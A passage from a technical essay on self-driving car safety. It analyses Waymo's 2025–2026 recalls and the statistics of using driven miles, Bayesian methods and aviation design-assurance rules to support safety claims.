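| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software |

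The figure of 4,488 comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and covers cars with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. According to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, at least one press report gave 3,871 for the November recalls. That number matches the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver.

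### Closed ramps in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). That month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also approved a larger ODD for Northern California. A map from the CPUC, the state's public utilities commission, shows the ODD as a shaded area, but it cannot show which lanes workers will close on a given night.

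Waymo described the first incidents in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Waymo robotaxis did the same five more times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. After a meeting the next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

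If workers place cones 40 metres apart, each gap is about eight times as long as a car, and a car travelling at 65 mph passes a cone every 1.4 seconds. Human drivers know that the cones mark a boundary, but software that detects each cone only as a small obstacle could steer between two of them without hitting anything.

Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car could detect every cone and still cross into the closed lane, for example to avoid a truck drifting towards it. That might be the right choice if the lane were empty, but it would be dangerous if people were working there.

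Waymo joined the two explanations with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had each problem. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). His description fits either explanation.

In its filing, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. Developers often use neural networks to recognise objects such as cones, but the filing does not attribute the fault to one. It does show that the cars could avoid hazards in open freeway lanes but sometimes behaved wrongly when workers had closed a lane.

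The 13 entries happened on only three days. If 100 independent drivers each had a 1% chance of entering a closure by mistake, the chance that seven or more would enter it would be about 1 in 14,000. Robotaxis run the same software, so their mistakes are not independent. If that software mishandles 1% of closures, nearly every robotaxi that reaches one of those closures may enter it, while none enters the other 99%. The filing does not give the exact locations of the seven May entries, but so many similar mistakes on one day suggest a common trigger.

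Shared software also lets Waymo restrict or update the whole fleet after a few incidents, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake at a closed ramp does not pass the lesson on to thousands of others.

### The June software remedy

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June, describes the freeway restriction as an interim measure while Waymo developed new software. The version of the recall form that NHTSA received the same day promised better performance around construction zones but gave few details. An updated version, from 2 July, lists these changes:

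- The software recognises freeway construction zones more reliably.
- It gives construction zones more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles in that situation.
- Waymo's staff can identify planned closures better and give a car more remote help if it enters one.

The first two changes correspond to the two explanations for the May entries. The third is a sensible backup, but it has the same weakness as Tesla's visibility detector, because a car that does not recognise a construction zone will not slow down for it.

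Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* dates the return to late July, perhaps because Waymo reopened freeway service in stages. SelfDrivingCars360 reports that Waymo called construction zones "an area of improvement".

The filing contains no test results for the new software. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need about 300 tests with no entries. The test closures would also have to resemble those the cars encounter in service, including closures at night and closures with missing or displaced cones.

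### More closed lanes and California's freeway ban

Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. An update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

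Two incidents in early November led the California DMV to act. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The two incidents were probably among the eight in Waymo's filing.

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car encountered a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. It tried to overtake the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

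Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway is similar because it also involves emergency vehicles, but it may have no cones or workers to trigger the improved response. Waymo did not describe in its filing how the software was supposed to treat police cars elsewhere on the freeway.

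The DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The spokesperson added that the latest incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May.

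Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt. None of the closed-lane incidents involved a collision either, but 11 incidents in 40 days, several on the same day, are hard to describe as isolated. The number of incidents alone is not enough to tell whether the June software helped, because Waymo's cars may have passed many more closures in October than in May. A fair comparison needs the share of closures the cars entered before and after the update.

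To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. This is much broader than showing that new software handles the closure at Burlingame.

### When an officer disappears from view

Waymo filed both November recalls on the 19th. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall over police signals followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

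Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car may therefore have treated an instruction to stop as no longer in force once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had a similar fault in 2018, when it discarded an object's earlier positions after the object's label changed.

A rule to obey an officer's signals must also cover what the car should do when it can no longer see the officer. If a bus passes between them for three seconds, the car should normally keep waiting, but it cannot wait forever, because the officer may have left. Engineers have to decide how long an instruction lasts and what can cancel it. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

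### Flooded roads and a narrower operating domain

The flood recall began with a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads.

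The car had therefore detected the hazard, but its software's response to possible flooding was inadequate for deep water on a faster road. So an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that flagged the flood as unusual would have added little.

Waymo has not explained why the speed of the road mattered. It may have mattered because stopping in fast traffic is also dangerous. Suppose a planner estimates a 5% chance that the water is too deep and assigns a penalty of 100 to driving into deep water. The expected penalty for driving on is 5. If the penalty for stopping is 2 on a quiet street and 10 on a fast road, the planner will stop on the street but keep driving on the fast road. A high enough estimate of the chance of deep water, or a high enough penalty for entering it, would make the planner stop on the fast road too.

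On the same day, before new software was ready, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, describes these restrictions as an interim remedy and requires Waymo to file an amended report that includes the final remedy.

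Narrowing the ODD is quick and makes the safety case easier to defend. If a car never uses freeways, the safety case needs no evidence about freeway closures. But the company must be able to enforce the new boundary. Software can keep a car off every freeway by checking a map, but keeping it away from floods requires a forecast, and water can collect where nobody predicted it. If the controls prevent 95% of encounters with flooded fast roads, the other 5% will still happen, and the software may slow the car without stopping it.

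Closed lanes are even harder to exclude. Road agencies can announce planned construction, but workers may start late, move a closure or put out cones after a crash. Waymo's update of 6 November appears to have relied on avoiding closures, but its cars entered three more within days. Waymo would have to give up all freeway driving to be confident that none of its cars would enter a closed freeway lane.

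That decision moves journeys that would have used a freeway onto surface streets, where they may last longer and where cars meet more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. A narrower ODD removes one hazard but may increase exposure to others, so its effect on overall safety depends on how well the cars handle the alternative routes.

### School buses and a conflict between two rules

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why some of its cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early.

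Waymo had also designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A school bus is therefore a vehicle that the car must wait for and one that it must not block. The fault developed in these steps:

1. A robotaxi stopped or slowed for a school bus.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other vehicles intended to do.
3. From these predictions, it sometimes calculated that the robotaxi was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
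4. The robotaxi moved forward to clear the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The rule against blocking priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The filing does not specify whether the new method used a neural network. Either way, a change to one part of the software exposed a conflict between two existing requirements elsewhere.

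Such conflicts are hard to find by testing each rule separately. A system with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most never conflict, but a new prediction method can change the circumstances in which any rule applies. Engineers would need to retest combinations after an update, even for rules they had not edited.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company found this event through its own monitoring. It linked the fault to no collisions and to 12 traffic citations, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way.

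### Whether the school bus fix worked

Austin school officials counted at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which a school district described a car that drove on while a student who had crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

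Some early violations could have involved cars without the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. That explanation became less plausible as violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy worked. Chen (2026) reported the inquiry three days later in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*. According to Claims Journal, it covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

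This is strong evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Suppose there were 20 violations in the eight weeks before the update and 30 in the 40 school weeks after it. Most violations would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to 0.75. The number of cars on the road and how often they encountered school buses may also have changed, so NHTSA needs to compare violations per encounter.

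The later violations may also have a different cause. NHTSA opened its original investigation, PE25013, after a report that a Waymo car had approached a stopped bus from a side street and passed in front of it. From that angle, the car's sensors may not have a clear view of the stop arm or the lights. A patch that stops cars from moving forward to clear the way might not help if the software had failed to detect that the bus was loading children.

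Waymo validated the update before installing it. Its filing does not describe the tests, but they evidently missed some situations in which a car might pass a bus illegally. Replaying the known incidents, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, cannot show that the software will respond correctly to a bus on a curve, at a junction or behind another vehicle.

### Does repeated patching converge?

A Waymo spokesperson described the November recall filings as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Wilkins. Waymo also argues that its cars reduce crashes overall, but a low overall crash rate does not show whether a patch has fixed a particular hazard.

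Companies have good reasons to fix faults as they appear. Gansch and Adee pointed out that some unforeseen situations come to light only when a system is in use. A company that monitors its fleet and responds quickly can also prevent a local mistake from being repeated across the country.

Ryan and McDermid are more sceptical of this approach to learned components in general, and expect it to close some gaps but leave others. Their argument was not about Waymo, whose filings do not show how much learned components contributed to the problems. The school bus recall suggests that similar gaps can arise between rules.

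Patching can bring rapid progress at first and very little later, even when every patch works perfectly. Suppose a fleet starts with ten common faults, each of which causes one failure per million miles. It also has 10,000 rare faults, each of which causes one failure per 10 billion miles. Together they cause 11 failures per million miles. If engineers permanently fix each fault the first time it appears, the expected failure rate after t million miles is

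10e^(−t) + e^(−t/10,000).

The rate falls to about 1.07 after five million miles, because the engineers have fixed nearly all the common faults, but it is still about 0.90 after a billion miles. Almost every remaining failure comes from a fault that has never appeared before, so fixing past incidents hardly changes the risk of the next one. A system with fewer rare faults would improve much further, but the company cannot tell in advance how many its system has.

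Real patches can also fail or introduce new faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Suppose each patch has a 70% chance of removing its target fault and a 20% chance of introducing another. Each patch then removes a net half a fault on average, so clearing 40 faults takes about 80 patches. If patches introduce faults as often as they remove them, the number of faults does not fall, however quickly the company works.

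These calculations assume that all faults are equally serious, and they leave out improvements that fix many at once. Better recognition of cones, for example, might prevent errors at thousands of closures. Such broad improvements are the best argument for Waymo's approach. The June software update improved recognition and priorities for construction zones in general, but cars were still entering closed lanes in November.

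The June recall concerned cones across a freeway lane, and the December 2025 recall concerned stopped school buses. Waymo knew about both hazards and had changed its software to deal with them, so rare, unforeseen hazards cannot fully explain the recalls. The later failures suggest that the patches worked in a narrower range of situations than Waymo had assumed when it kept its cars on those roads or returned them there.

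## Miles driven as evidence: what a good average can and cannot show

When critics point to particular faults, Waymo generally answers that its cars crash much less often than people do. This is the strongest statistical argument for a system whose inner behaviour nobody fully understands, because an assessor can count how often the cars hurt somebody without knowing how their networks recognise a cone or a pedestrian. The count also covers every hazard the cars have met, including those no engineer thought of.

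### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers, using the crash reports it must send to NHTSA. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles, including crashes that other drivers caused.

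| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published reductions using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. They treat the human rate as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it depends on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts.

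Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% less frequent, those involving cyclists 86% and those involving motorcyclists 82%. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%. Across the cities, the reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and state mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which can change the benchmark a great deal. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, reports that after the commercial launch in San Francisco, the expected human crash rate on the cars' routes was over 30% above the county's average.

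Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of their studies. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

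The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate.

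The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement of each report. They rated only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes across all companies as serious enough to count. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's, the reduction would have been 36%. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the differences may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. The injury figures are less affected by this problem, and they agree closely with Waymo's own.

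### Objections to the human benchmark

One objection is that the benchmark is too easy to beat because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on present-day traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also points to the insurance study, where its cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models. Even if careful drivers had half the benchmark's rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

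Critics can also question the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments.

Robotaxis often drive empty between trips, so fewer people can be injured in a collision, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out in its report on the IIHS study. Waymo accepts that this explains part of the benefit, but says that its figures include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

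Some comparisons make robotaxis look worse than they are. According to Waymo's national figures, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. If it were compared with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear about 1.8 times as dangerous.

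The comparison leaves out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to the Inquirer. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of the cities has much snow. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it leaves out the incidents in which robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anything, even though these showed a weakness that could have killed road workers.

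Most of this research comes from Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a growing dataset makes it easier to pick out favourable results, and recommend that companies publish their benchmarks and reporting periods in advance. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

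### How many miles without a failure are enough?

Crash rates are easy to measure because crashes are common. Deaths are much rarer, and a fleet may drive for a long time without one. Suppose each mile carries the same small probability λ of a fatal failure, independently of the others. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn).

An assessor wants to reject the possibility that the rate is λ or higher. If a fleet with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, the assessor can do so with 95% confidence. In general, setting e^(−λn) equal to the accepted chance of error α gives

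n = ln(1/α) / λ.

For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so to rule out a given failure rate, the fleet must drive about three times the average distance between failures at that rate.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result is 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the distance falls to 3.9 million miles.

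Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the distance needed to bound the death rate, but that distance assumes no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a simulation covers the ways people cause deaths, but not new ways software might cause them.

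Proving an improvement over human drivers takes much longer than ruling out a death rate as bad as theirs. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% improvement, it would have to drive 215 billion. For a death rate half the human one, the same formula gives roughly 1.1 billion. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, driving 1.1 billion miles would take between five and six years, and 11 billion would take 55.

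Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling their cars. Waymo's results do not contradict this, because the company collected nearly all of those miles after it had put driverless cars on public roads, having decided on other grounds that they were safe enough.

### Three billion flight hours

Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so λ is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the formula gives about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft that each flew ten hours a day would need about 820 years to fly that many hours.

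NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two possible ways around it. The first was to fit a trend to the failures that testers find and fix, then extrapolate that trend. They showed that this still requires far too much testing.

The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one fails, another may still work. As with Tesla's driving software and its visibility detector, the benefit depends on how often both fail together. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, the pair fails once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often. Engineers cannot assume that the overlap is smaller than this, and measuring it takes about as long as testing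 the pair directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument, which treats the unknown failure rate as something to which an assessor can assign probabilities. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference between possible rates and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is

∫ e^(−2λt) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = (1/2t) / (1/t) = 1/2.

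So a system that has run perfectly for ten years has an even chance of running perfectly for another ten. That is useful for deciding whether to operate it for another month, but it is far too weak to support a claim about a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argued that most of the confidence in such a claim must come from other evidence, before the test begins.

### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

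A Bayesian calculation can combine road miles with earlier evidence, such as a proof that a simple backup system works. It normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify such a distribution, and when few or no failures have been recorded, the result depends heavily on it.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied to cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the least favourable. For a car with no failures, their theorem implies that claiming a rate below p with confidence c requires

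n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε) miles.

Suppose the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than the human rate, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a rate just above the human one, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is about 99% for a car that meets the goal and 47% for the bad car. Multiplying these by 90% and 10% gives 0.893 and 0.047, so after 69 million miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the goal rises to 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

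The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million. The formula also gives zero miles when θ equals c, because an assessor who is 95% sure beforehand needs no test to be 95% sure afterwards. CBI shows how much of the final claim comes from driving and how much from the assessor's prior belief, but somebody still has to justify that belief.

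Such a justification is hard to find for a system built around neural networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and are simple enough to verify, like the monitors in Cofer's taxiing system. They also show that CBI can require many more miles than ordinary statistics after failures. With 43 deaths on record, showing that the death rate is 20% below that of human drivers takes 79 billion miles under CBI, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

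All these calculations assume that a failure in one mile does not change the chance of a failure in the next. This assumption may not hold for robotaxis that run the same software in the same storm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended CBI to such cases by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

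### A good average with a dangerous exception

A low overall crash rate can hide a high rate in a rare condition, just as 90% coverage in runway detection could hide poor coverage in fog. In the invented figures below, a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles, 0.1% of them in dense fog at night. The last column gives the injury crashes that human drivers would have over the same miles.

| Condition | Miles | Robotaxi injury crashes | Human injury crashes |
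|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 99.9 million | 60 | 370 |
| Dense fog at night | 0.1 million | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 million | 70 | 371 |

The fleet has 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but in fog it is ten times as dangerous as they are. A confidence interval around the 81% figure does not show the higher risk in fog.

The average can also become convincing before the fleet first crashes in fog. After five million miles, the fleet would probably have had three or four crashes, compared with an expected 19 for human drivers. Only 5,000 of those miles would have been in fog, and there would be a 61% chance that the fleet had not yet crashed there.

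To bound the crash rate in one condition, a company can count only the miles driven in that condition. If the condition makes up a share q of all driving, the total distance needed is ln(1/α)/(qλ). For example, a fleet must drive 300,000 miles in fog without a crash to show that its rate there is no worse than the human rate in the table, 10 crashes per million miles. If fog makes up 0.1% of its driving, the fleet must drive 300 million miles in total. Testing on a closed track can reduce this distance, but only for conditions that the testers know to reproduce.

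The company also needs records that separate the conditions and the kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that records only "four failures" would be the same if all four were missed hazards. They found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

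### Does the exception matter if total harm falls?

In the invented example, replacing human drivers with the robotaxis prevents 301 injury crashes. Banning the fleet because of its record in fog would cause far more injuries than the fog does. Kalra later co-wrote a RAND report on this point, and Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes her as saying that introducing cars when they are "just better than average" could save up to half a million lives. The average is the right measure for choosing between this fleet and human drivers on these roads and in this weather.

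But a company rarely has only those two options. It could also keep its cars off the road in fog, which would remove one-seventh of the fleet's crashes and only a thousandth of its miles. If people drove those miles instead, they would have about one crash. A low average is no reason to leave such a risk in place, provided the company can recognise the condition in time.

The exception also matters when the mix of driving changes. The fleet's rate of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles was accurate for the original mix of driving. If the company expands with the same cars to a region where dense fog makes up 5% of the miles, the fleet's rate rises to about 5.6, while the human rate rises only to 4.0. The robotaxis become more dangerous than human drivers once fog exceeds about 3.3% of their driving.

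A fleet may benefit passengers across a city while putting road workers at night or children beside a school bus at greater risk. The people at greater risk have not agreed to this exchange and may gain little from it. We cannot judge whether it is fair from the total number of crashes prevented, so a safety case needs separate limits on the risk to such groups as well as a limit on the average risk.

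### How much of the record carries over

When the RAND report appeared, Peter Bishop calculated on a system-safety mailing list that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate as good as that of human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions". Statistical generalisation bounds for neural networks need a similar assumption, which a new city, type of road or software release can break.

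*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the same version of the software, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. This is reasonable because a new release can introduce new faults. A single Waymo release in August 2025 introduced the fault with school buses, and no number of miles on earlier releases could have revealed it. But a company that updates its software every few weeks would never accumulate 275 million miles on one version.

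Waymo pools the data from all its releases. It argues that dividing the data would make the statistics too weak, and that researchers commonly pool different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature such as automatic braking. It uses the crash comparison to measure the effect of its service so far, and a separate safety case, with its own tests, to decide whether a new release is ready.

Another argument for pooling is that the reduction in injury crashes was 80% at 7.1 million miles and 82% at 271.3 million, after many releases and several new cities. This suggests that Waymo's process for developing and checking software usually produces safe results, which gives some reason for confidence in the next release. But the sample size for that claim is the number of releases and cities, not the number of miles. Waymo has lower injury rates than human drivers in all five places it reports.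 These places are not a random sample, because Waymo chose where to start. Even if they were, five successes out of five would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to 45% of similar places.

With CBI, an assessor can give partial credit for miles driven elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough to support the claim in the earlier example. The company now wants to make the same claim for city B, and the assessor has confidence φ that the car is at least as safe there as in city A.

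| Confidence φ that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed in B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt requires 19 million miles of driving. With 20% doubt, the company needs more miles in B than it needed in A, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied directly only to A. The same calculation applies to a new software version in the same city.

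Driving much further in A eventually stops helping. A very long clean record there makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect in A, but it could still be much worse in B.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the usual practice of accepting or discarding old evidence as a whole. Their example is a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. In their calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios accumulate.

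That exchange rate depends on the assumed confidence that conditions are no worse, which people estimate from features such as rain and darkness. If Ryan and McDermid are right that different things are difficult for networks than for people, an assessor could be 90% confident for reasons that have little to do with how the network behaves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the car's software doesn't change, and leave updates to future work.

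Companies can limit the damage from a wrong estimate by expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small fleet and uses each period without failures to justify a slightly larger one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after a million miles without a failure, the chance of another million without one is 50%, but the chance of another 100,000 is 91%. Each small step needs only a short prediction, which is more likely to hold, and if the new city or release is worse than expected, fewer cars are on the road when the company finds out.

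## Aviation and road vehicle rules: what developers must show about untested conditions

A robotaxi company can start with a few cars and expand as it accumulates miles, but an aircraft maker needs approval before it can carry passengers, and it cannot first fly three billion hours without a failure. Aviation regulators therefore judge software largely on how engineers developed and checked it. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights back to requirements as they can with conventional code, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out since 2019 what developers should supply instead.

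### From the CoDANN reports to a proposed rule

EASA first worked for ten months with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software. The resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), appeared in March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its example. A follow-up project studied a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of both projects.

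The most influential result of the first project was a development process shaped like a W. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and then climbs through tests that check each level of requirements. The W adds steps in the middle for data and training:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned component.
2. They collect, label and prepare separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
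3. They choose the candidate network designs and the measures of performance.
4. They train the candidates and use the validation data to select one.
5. They evaluate that network on the test data, including how well it should perform on new inputs and how it fails.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
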